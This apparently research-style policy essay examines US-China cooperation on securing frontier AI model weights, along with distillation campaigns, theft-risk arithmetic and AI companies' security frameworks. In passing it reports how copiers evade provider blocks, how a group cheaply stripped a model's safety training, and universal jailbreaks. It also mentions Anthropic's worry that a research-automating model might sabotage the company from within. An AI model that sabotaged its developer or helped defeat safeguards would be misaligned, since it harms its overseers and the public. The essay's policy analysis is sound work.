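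The RAND commentary concludes that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, mainly because safety research can also make models more capable. Training a model on human ratings, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. This concern applies much less to guarding weights. Locking a server room doesn't make the model inside more capable, so weight security is one of the easier parts of AI safety to share.

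Someone still has to decide which advice is harmless. The NSA, which both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, is the US agency best able to judge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the NSA will insist on a major role in assessing frontier models, but says an intelligence agency is not an obvious participant in the first talks with China. The US government will also keep its benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities in AI models secret under a June 2026 executive order, because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations.

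A list of security measures is less sensitive than that benchmark, but what experts emphasize can also reveal sensitive information. If American experts spend an hour on one item and skip the next, their Chinese listeners will wonder why. The third premise is therefore strongest when civilians give the advice and stick to published standards, and it weakens as the advice becomes more specific.

### Parallel steps instead of a deal

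In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most developed argument for exchanging information without trust. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they identify, test for and reduce a short list of risks. The initial list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure.

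Each side would adopt measures without requiring the other to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government favoured this policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

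They don't list weight security by name. The nearest item is an exchange of techniques that keep models within safe environments and "harden attack surfaces", meaning the places where an intruder could get in. They reject more ambitious plans, such as industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal that the two governments define red lines on several matters, including model theft. A red line that forbade the governments themselves to steal models would undo tiered cooperation, because it would require them to give up the spying that the lower tier doesn't restrict.

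Parallel steps suit weight security because a country gains from guarding its own labs whatever its rival does. Securing American labs helps stop criminals from stealing American models and using them against Americans. The same criminals might use a stolen Chinese model instead, so Washington also gains when Chinese labs improve their security. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes the general point that limited cooperation doesn't require trust in Beijing. Both sides only have to recognise that a catastrophic AI failure would not be confined to one country.

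But a country acting in its own interest will tend to spend less on preventing theft than would be best for everyone, because it bears the full cost of prevention but only part of the damage. A gang that steals a model from a lab in one country, for example, could use it against hospitals all over the world. The labs may want to spend even less than their country does, since security slows their research. Exchanging security practices can make SL3 cheaper to reach, but only a firm commitment would correct the incentive to underspend, and MacCarthy and Schonander don't want one.

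The meetings carry risks even if they don't require trust. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Even at a meeting about door locks, each delegation learns who runs security on the other side, which could help an intelligence service find people to recruit.

Chinese companies also have reason not to take American security advice on faith. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and according to Xiao, Alibaba then banned the model internally. Because the security measures are public, a suspicious company can check each piece of advice against other sources and ignore whatever looks odd.

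Who attends the talks also matters, because diplomats would have little use for advice on securing a server that stores model weights. When the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks drifted towards politics and trade.

### Leaving rivals a way in for the sake of deterrence

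*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closer than any other work to proposing the whole bargain, though by a different line of argument. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

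"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major state could let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, with anything from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. Each state can foresee this, so it has a reason not to try to dominate the others. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

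This works only if a state can find out what its rival is doing and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat espionage and sabotage between rivals as part of what keeps the peace. They draw an analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that both would stay vulnerable.

They take a much harder line on terrorists and other rogue actors, whom they want to keep away from dangerous AI altogether. They want weights protected against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they do not ask for protection against the most capable states. This is roughly the lower tier. They also cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union, as a precedent for helping a former enemy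 keep dangerous things out of the wrong hands.

Together, these positions amount to security against terrorists, continued access for rival states, and a precedent for help. But they justify the access differently from the reconstructed argument, in which each government tolerates the other's spying so that it can keep spying too. Hendrycks and colleagues see some mutual exposure as good because it restrains both sides.

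Their argument supports a limit on security less directly than it seems. A missile can destroy a data centre whether the weights inside are protected at SL2 or SL5, and an attack on the power supply doesn't require stealing them. Deterrence depends most on knowing how far a project has got, and a single well-informed employee could reveal that without copying any weights. The argument therefore counts more against sealing a lab off completely than against securing its weights. In practice the two overlap, since the vetted staff and isolated networks of SL5 would also keep out a spy who only wanted to know how the project was going.

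Deterrence also conflicts with the secrecy that ordinary spying needs. A threat of sabotage works only if its target believes it. But an intelligence service that proved its access to a data centre to deter a rival would lose that access, because a hidden device is useful only while nobody there suspects it.

### What each service keeps and loses

The fourth premise, that each service keeps its elite access, is true, but spy services also use simpler methods. RAND rates 29 kinds of attack as likely to work for a top-priority state operation against an ordinary company, and 13 of them are also likely to work for a criminal syndicate. To keep criminals out, a lab must therefore make nearly half of a leading service's best attacks harder.

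This hurts some intelligence services more than others. Suppose two services, A and B, each have 20 footholds in the other country's labs. A has many elite teams and gained most of its footholds by placing agents or chaining several unknown flaws, both of which are hard. B has few such teams and relies mostly on stolen passwords and bribes, which are easier. The labs in both countries then reach SL3, which in this example closes every foothold gained by the easier methods and none gained by the harder ones.

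| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Footholds before | 20 | 20 |
| Gained by cheap methods | 8 | 16 |
| Gained by hard methods | 12 | 4 |
| Footholds after | 12 | 4 |
| Share lost | 40% | 80% |

The two services started with the same number of footholds, but A now has three times as many as B. A can also recover faster, because it has more teams able to get through the new defences, while B has hardly any to move. But each team A moves to an AI lab has to leave some other target, such as a ministry or an arms maker.

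Footholds in real labs would not divide so neatly, because SL3's searches for hidden devices may also find one that an elite team installed. If searches exposed a quarter of the hard-won footholds, A would have nine left and B three. The counts also don't measure how valuable each foothold is. One agent on the research staff may be worth more than sixteen stolen passwords, and if B's four remaining footholds are that good, it has lost less than the table suggests.

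The labs' starting level of security also matters. If a country's labs are badly protected, its rival has had easy access to them and loses more when they improve. Public evidence doesn't show whether Washington or Beijing is more like A, or whose labs currently leak more. Each intelligence service presumably has a much clearer view of itself than of the other.

An equal agreement can therefore have very unequal effects, which gives B's chiefs a reason to oppose it, though a fairly weak one. B's losses come from better security in A's labs, which A's government wants anyway. Refusing to cooperate would save B's footholds only if A's labs needed B's help to reach SL3. By cooperating, a service gives up only the access it loses sooner because its own government's advice helped the rival's labs. If the advice covers measures that are already public, that is probably a small part of the total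 loss.

Intelligence services outside the agreement could lose the most. A smaller country with no elite hacking teams might have only the kind of access to American and Chinese labs that is easy to get, and SL3 would cut off most of it. Washington and Beijing may well see this as a benefit.

### Terrorists can wait for open models

Instead of stealing a lab's model, a patient terrorist could wait for an open model to catch up and download that. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that this takes only a few months. Criminals already use the models available to them. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

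The release of open models also casts some doubt on the first premise. The Transpacifica post *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that the Chinese government had the power to limit them and had not used it, which suggested that officials were not worried enough about the security risks. Much the same applies to the US government, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models. A government that really feared terrorists getting frontier models might be expected to object when companies published models that were nearly as capable.

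Beijing has since become more cautious. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a ranking in the world's top ten models. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Exporters had to register the listed technologies at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), though it was less clear what counts as exporting a model, since models don't pass through ports.

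Companies have become more cautious too. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities before release. An analyst told them that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. A government would restrict these models whether it wanted to keep an asset to itself or feared terrorists, so the restrictions don't show how much Beijing fears terrorists. They do increase the number of models worth guarding.

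SL3 keeps terrorists from obtaining a model with no open equivalent for as long as the security works. For other models, it delays their access until an open model catches up. A few months is enough to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, if the people who must repair them can use the model during that time. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access for this purpose through a programme called Project Glasswing. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that no Chinese institution was included. China would therefore benefit less from the delay that better security at American labs provides.

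An agreement could also try to cover open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss with China how to make them safer but would not press it to give them up, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, which MacCarthy (2026) wrote alone, goes further and proposes safety reviews for all models before release. The United States could enforce them through the websites and cloud companies that distribute open models. Loke and Casper consider open models an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on, since anyone can download and test them, so neither government has to take the other's word.

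Securing labs is not enough, as the objection says, and the case for doing so applies only to models that companies keep closed. But a terrorist is still worse off waiting for a comparable open model than stealing a closed one. The wait lasts a few months, when the closed model is newest and defenders know least about what it can do.

### Nobody can see where a rival stopped

A lab's security level is much harder to check than an open model. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered launchers and huge radars that satellites could photograph, but satellite images can't show how many layers of defence a lab has. If Chinese labs secretly moved from SL3 to SL4, American spies would lose access that Washington thought the arrangement had preserved. Beijing would have the same worry about American labs.

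A spy service can judge a rival's security by whether its own operations still succeed, but this is a poor measure. An operation can fail because of a single alert guard, and one that seems to succeed may have found a decoy. A government also can't easily complain that a rival has become too hard to steal from, since it would have to admit that it tried.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that third parties might check a lab's security without access to the weights, and compares this to nuclear safeguards inspections. Such a check could show that a lab had reached a minimum level of security. It would be far harder to show that the lab had not exceeded a maximum, because inspectors would have to establish that it had no further defences, and the lab would have every reason to hide any it had. The lab would also be proving to a rival that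 the rival could still get in, and no sensible head of security would agree to that.

Governments would do better not to promise a maximum. Each government can stop its advice at SL3 without limiting the security that anyone builds. It knows where its own advice stops, so it has nothing to verify on that point. It would still want to know that the other side's labs had reached the minimum, which inspectors could check, because a lab stuck at SL2 endangers both countries.

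This makes the fourth premise a forecast rather than a guarantee. Elite intelligence services will keep their access as long as the upper security levels stay slow and expensive to build. That seems likely for some years, but neither government can promise it. Most governments could probably accept this, since spy services have never had a guarantee that their targets would stay poorly protected.

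The deterrence argument is harder to adjust in this way, because it depends on rivals staying vulnerable to sabotage and on each of them knowing it. A state that secretly secured its labs could block at least the less overt kinds of sabotage, and its rival might find out only after its AI project had succeeded.

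## The case for protecting weights against states as well

Tiered cooperation accepts that a rival's best spies will keep getting into the labs, but many people in Washington see those spies as the main reason to guard the labs. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five American AI companies in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that all of humanity could be at risk if a hostile non-state group stole an advanced model's weights, and that America could lose its lead if China stole them. SL3 deals mainly with theft by non-state groups. The case for security above SL3 usually starts from theft by China, but theft by a state can also make theft by terrorists more likely.

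### Labs as strategic sites

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares leading labs to private nuclear facilities and objects that the US government treats them as ordinary companies. He would sort models by risk and leave low-risk ones unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose their safety tests, and the state would enforce secrecy around the weights and any new algorithms. High-risk models would get something close to military protection, with government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets. A model's risk would depend on how well it plans and acts on its own, whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them, and whether it has military uses.

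Arnold relies heavily on an April 2025 report by the American firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses. The first is sabotage and the second reveals only the architecture, so neither is evidence that a state has taken a frontier lab's weights. Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to some frontier weights. Alper notes that few cases of weight theft are publicly known, but that is weak reassurance because most state intrusions never become public.

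In The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney worry most about unreleased models, both future products still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research. A thief could use such a model to train smaller, cheaper ones, a tactic Covino and Delaney call "take and transfer". That would let Chinese developers benefit from American research spending and get around the limits on chip exports. Covino and Delaney also fear that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do.

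An unreleased model is easier to seal off than one the lab sells, because no customers depend on it. But its main users are the lab's own researchers, and every restriction would affect them.

Preventing state theft also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on who wins the race. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that a government willing to steal a model would probably use it less carefully than its developer had planned to. Such a government is likely to feel that it is behind and has to hurry. It could also remove the model's safety training cheaply, as Ladish's group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

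### What Washington has done

Arnold criticised the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 for its light touch. The plan did call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and for defence and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint attack exercises, help vet staff, improve data-centre security and support research that companies can't do alone. RAND expected labs to need similar help to reach SL5. But companies can decline the help, and the memorandum doesn't specify what level of protection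 they should reach.

Under the same memorandum, the director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technology. So the US government plans to increase its intelligence work on other countries' AI while protecting its own labs from foreign spies.

Congress has considered several bills:

- U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the NSA write a "playbook" for defending AI technology from theft. A Senate version followed in November 2025 and was still only a proposal in February 2026, according to AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy.
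- A Senate bill of 29 September 2026 covers large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).
- The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would give the NSA access to powerful models before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. Its reviews would look for dangerous abilities rather than weak security. They would still partly meet Covino and Delaney's concern that officials know too little about unreleased models.

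These bills will lapse if they do not pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use the year-end defence bill to tighten limits on chip exports.

Legislators are also still trying to find out how secure the labs are. In the spring of 2026, two Republican senators asked nine companies whether they were confident they could stop Chinese state-backed thieves from stealing their weights, and what they would need if they weren't, according to *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (盧, 2026). In letters in the autumn, Khanna asked for a list of known attempts.

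### A stolen copy can be stolen again

Even someone who is worried only about terrorists has a reason to protect weights against states. A state that steals a model has to keep the copy somewhere, and others can then steal it from there.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose criminals and terrorists have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the lab. Two foreign sites also hold stolen copies, and the same groups have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from each site. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 11.6%, nearly six times the lab's own risk. Even if the lab's own risk were zero, the chance would still be about 9.8%.

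The risks are probably not fully independent. A gang that can rob one site may be able to rob another, and all three sites may run the same flawed software. Such links make the chance of at least one theft lower than 11.6%, but it must still lie between 5%, the risk at a single foreign site, and 12%, the sum of the three risks.

The other assumptions matter more. One is that both foreign sites already have a copy. If each has only an even chance of having one, the total falls to about 6.8%. A spy service that has gone to great trouble to steal a model will presumably guard it well, and terrorists can't rob a site they don't know about. If the risk is therefore only 0.5% at each of two sites that hold copies, the total is about 3%. The second theft also happens later than the first, when open models may have caught up.

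But the true figure could be much higher, because a state steals a model to use it. Suppose it gives copies to its army, several companies and a few universities, so that ten foreign sites hold one, each with a 5% risk. The total risk is then about 41%. A state could also pass the model to an armed group it supports, or let a company publish a model built from it, and then terrorists wouldn't have to steal anything.

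Public evidence can't settle which of these cases is closest to reality, because it includes so few thefts of weights. The nearest evidence concerns models that Chinese companies built with help from American models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that Beijing deliberately promotes the release of open weights. Extracting abilities and then releasing the new model's weights doesn't require stealing any weights, but it can give anyone with a suitable computer some of a closed model's abilities.

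The argument also applies to American spies. If an American agency steals a Chinese model, third parties have one more place to steal it from.

### What a state can copy without breaking in

Chinese companies extracted these abilities mainly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American agency for civilian cyber defence) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

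According to the advisory, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send many requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. If an American provider blocks one route, the software switches to another. The companies then use the answers as training data, along with the reasoning steps when they can get them. The agencies say this greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a frontier model.

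The advisory is one government's accusation against a rival's companies, and at least one detail looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported the same practice, which supports the broader claim.

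If a company can obtain much of a model's ability through customer accounts, its government has less need to steal the weights. SL5 would do little to stop this kind of copying, known as distillation, because a model that serves customers has to send them answers. Providers have to defend against it by vetting accounts and monitoring how people use them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggest that providers vary their answers to suspected copiers, show less of the model's reasoning, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. Legislators have proposed voluntary standards against distillation and sanctions on foreign companies that engage in it.

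Distillation has limits that stealing weights doesn't. It can't copy a model that a lab keeps to itself, because the copier must be able to query it. It captures only the abilities that the copier thinks to ask about and the provider doesn't block. The copier also needs a decent model of their own to train, and the chips to train it. A thief with the weights can ask the model anything without the provider blocking or noticing the queries.

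So distillation reduces the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, but hardly affects the value of stealing one that is unreleased or available only to selected customers. A government that can afford top-tier protection for only a few models should therefore start with the unreleased and restricted ones.

### Slow, costly and perhaps impossible

Critics usually reply that SL5 would take years, cost a great deal and hinder research, and that it might still not work.

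Arnold argues for starting work on secure data centres now, because they take years to build while models improve within months. But if he is right about both timescales, the first very dangerous models will exist before the data centres meant to protect them, and labs would need SL3 and SL4 in the meantime.

On cost, he wants the government to invest alongside the labs and to limit the strictest rules to high-risk models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a larger joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models at a few well-guarded facilities. This would leave fewer sites to protect, but each would hold more valuable models, so a single theft could do more damage.

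Advocates have a weaker answer to the objection that restrictions would slow research. Arnold points out that most AI development would remain unregulated, but he would restrict the models that frontier labs care about most. The stronger reply is that theft could reduce America's lead over China by more than the restrictions would. In 2025 Covino and Delaney cited estimates that China was seven to ten months behind.

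Suppose the rules slow an American lab's research by a fifth for two years, so that it loses almost five months of progress. If its lead is eight months and one theft would erase that lead, the rules protect the lead only if they reduce the chance of theft by about 60 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a system that nobody has built yet. The case for the rules would be much easier to make if the slowdown were smaller, or if theft of the model could do more harm than losing the lead.

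In response to doubts that SL5 is achievable, Ladish says that it requires no new fundamental science, unlike making AI systems reliably do what people want. His own example of the F-35 fighter is less encouraging. China stole many of the plans, even though the intellectual property had cost over $50 billion and the American government had strong reasons to protect it. Covino and Delaney acknowledge that some experts think commercial products alone cannot currently defend internet-connected systems against states. They propose government help, but the American government failed to protect the F-35 plans.

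However, the advocates' argument works even if security is imperfect. If better protection cut each foreign site's chance of holding a stolen copy from 50% to 10%, the total risk in the earlier example would fall from 6.8% to about 3%.

### Hardening at home and cooperating on the lower tier

The two camps' positions are largely compatible, because a government can advise a rival only up to SL3 and still take its own labs to SL5. Both policies reduce onward theft. Better security at home makes it less likely that a foreign state gets a copy, and helping a rival reach SL3 makes a copy in a foreign lab harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. In the table below, there are again two foreign sites, and the original lab's risk stays at 2% a year, though SL5 would probably lower it too. All the figures are invented.

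| Chance that each foreign site has a copy | Total risk if thieves have a 5% chance at a site with a copy | Total risk if cooperation cuts that chance to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| 10% (after hardening at home) | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Cooperation lowers the risk by nearly three percentage points when foreign states can easily steal the model, but by only about half a point when they can't. It is therefore most useful before SL5 exists. The benefit would be smaller if spy services kept stolen models in their own buildings, because advice to commercial labs might never reach those services.

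A government that combines the policies has to keep two kinds of advice separate. American agencies could help American labs with SL4 and SL5 under the June memorandum, while civilian experts discussed only published SL3 measures with Chinese labs. The proposed AI Cyber Defense Act makes a similar separation. It would have the government work with industry to develop standards against distillation but exclude companies based in China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

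### Why a rival might object

Beijing might agree to cooperate on SL3 because it expects its best spies to keep their access to American labs. If those labs then moved to SL5, China would lose much of that access, while American spies could still get into Chinese labs at SL3. Chinese officials could cite the June memorandum as evidence that Washington had planned this, since it orders both better protection at home and more intelligence work on foreign AI.

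China could respond by hardening its own labs. Each side would then know less about the other, but terrorists would have fewer stolen copies to find, and cooperation on SL3 could continue.

A more dangerous response would be for a rival to steal as much as possible before the American labs became harder to break into. It can see at least some of the construction of secure data centres, so its spy service would have plenty of warning. Labs could reduce this danger by protecting their most capable unreleased models first instead of waiting until every site was ready.

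Beijing might also assume the worst about an American lab's unreleased models if its spies could no longer see them. The deterrence argument for leaving labs exposed rests largely on this danger. Talks about testing and a channel for reporting incidents could replace a little of the lost information, but neither government is likely to tell the other everything a good spy could find out, or to believe everything it hears.

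Washington could at least avoid accusations of bad faith by saying from the start that American labs would go beyond SL3. China might then value the cooperation less, since it would have no reason to expect lasting access. But China would still gain from keeping criminals and terrorists out of its own labs.

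## Rules that already stop short of state attackers

Washington and Beijing would have precedents for excusing a private owner from stopping a state. AI companies, the European Union and American nuclear regulators have written rules on which attackers an owner must withstand, and most of these rules are stricter about criminals and terrorists than about governments. They are the best available evidence of how people word such a limit and how long they keep it unchanged.

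### Anthropic's list of attackers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to tighten its security as its models became more dangerous. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the numbers are Anthropic's own, separate from RAND's. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights. Anthropic sorted them like this:

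| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new kind of attack or a recruited insider |
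| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and any insider working for a state |

Anthropic's ASL-3 covers some attacks by states, depending on how they are targeted. It covers a foreign spy service sending the same deceptive email to a thousand companies, but not an attack the service builds for Anthropic alone. This line is easier to apply than one between states and everyone else, because a security team usually sees how an attack works long before it learns who is behind it.

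Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by saying it expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not by claiming that it couldn't stop them. That is plausible for weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that mainly helps beginners. But this reasoning covers only the state's own use of the model, not the danger that terrorists might get hold of the state's copy.

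The company also intended to end the exemption as models improved. It planned an ASL-4 standard that would protect weights against states, and would require at least that standard for any model that dramatically accelerated AI research. It expected to need the same standard for models that substantially helped a state's weapons programme.

States were less clearly outside ASL-3 at first. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) also wanted the standard to make theft significantly expensive for advanced attackers such as states. A revision in October 2024 introduced the division into attackers in and out of scope.

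### Which insiders count

Anthropic changed the part about insiders on 14 May 2025. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so a researcher who works with the weights every day counts as a sophisticated insider even with no hacking experience.

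Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The timing made some critics suspect that the company couldn't meet the older wording, but public evidence doesn't settle whether they were right.

The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first concerns weapons. Anthropic feared large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It judged that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The second concerns models that automate AI research. Here Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself might sabotage the company from within, which generally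 doesn't depend on theft.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a small number of possible thieves can add up to a large risk. Suppose 50 employees can get at the weights and each has a 0.2% chance of stealing them in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.5% a year. Each employee's chance would have to be ten times smaller to bring the total down to 1%. One theft could also do more lasting damage than a jailbreak, which the company can repair. Anthropic may know enough about its staff to consider theft very unlikely, but it can't conclude that from their small number alone.

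RAND puts insiders in OC3, so after this change ASL-3 promised less than SL3. But the controls Anthropic planned in October 2024 were much the same as those RAND recommends at SL3. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), they included approval by more than one person for access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and regular searches for hidden listening devices. A company can therefore adopt most of a level's measures without promising that they will stop everyone the level is meant to stop.

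People can also disagree about who is an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that model weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic's policy covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, and the author doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team working inside one of those companies. The author's best guess was that Anthropic counted the companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, which would put the executives outside the policy's scope. The author called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider". Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without seeing the contracts and controls. Two governments that had agreed to keep out "non-state attackers and insiders" could end up in a similar argument.

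### What the 2026 policy kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

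In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. It recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 only as an industry-wide measure, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate research in fields such as weapons and AI. For models that could automate research, it also recommends that developers be able to restrain insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

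In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. So practicality, as well as expected harm, now influences where the company's firm commitments end.

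The new policy no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so for future models it prefers to specify what a developer must argue about its risks and which actors the argument must cover. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still aims to be highly protected against "most attackers", but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do, security that mainly stops non-state attackers would no longer be enough by Anthropic's own recommendations.

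Anthropic is also experimenting with security well above ASL-3, so its promise to stop criminals evidently doesn't keep it from preparing for states. *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to find out how the company's work would function on isolated networks, in case the world's best-resourced attackers target it. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it had not concentrated on physical security. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

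Anthropic also writes in the July policy that attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to be treated as threats to each other's weights. Applied to rival states, this would let a lab stop below state-proof security, because whoever stole its model would have to keep it safe. But that arrangement would require far more trust than tiered cooperation does. The US government would have to believe that a Chinese agency with a stolen American model was applying the safeguards both countries had agreed on. It would also have to stop caring about its lead, which a safety regime does not protect.

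### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers are less precise about which attackers their security must stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of capability, and lists types of controls such as access management, supply chain checks and independent audits. It does not specify which attackers the company must stop and which it may disregard. OpenAI thus avoids openly conceding anything to states, but outsiders cannot tell whether the controls are good enough.

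The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels. They tie several misuse risks to security generally aligned with SL2, and recommend SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

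xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses the simplest wording. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it claimed security sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. The sentence is nearly a definition of the lower tier, but it doesn't mention insiders or say how xAI would demonstrate the claim.

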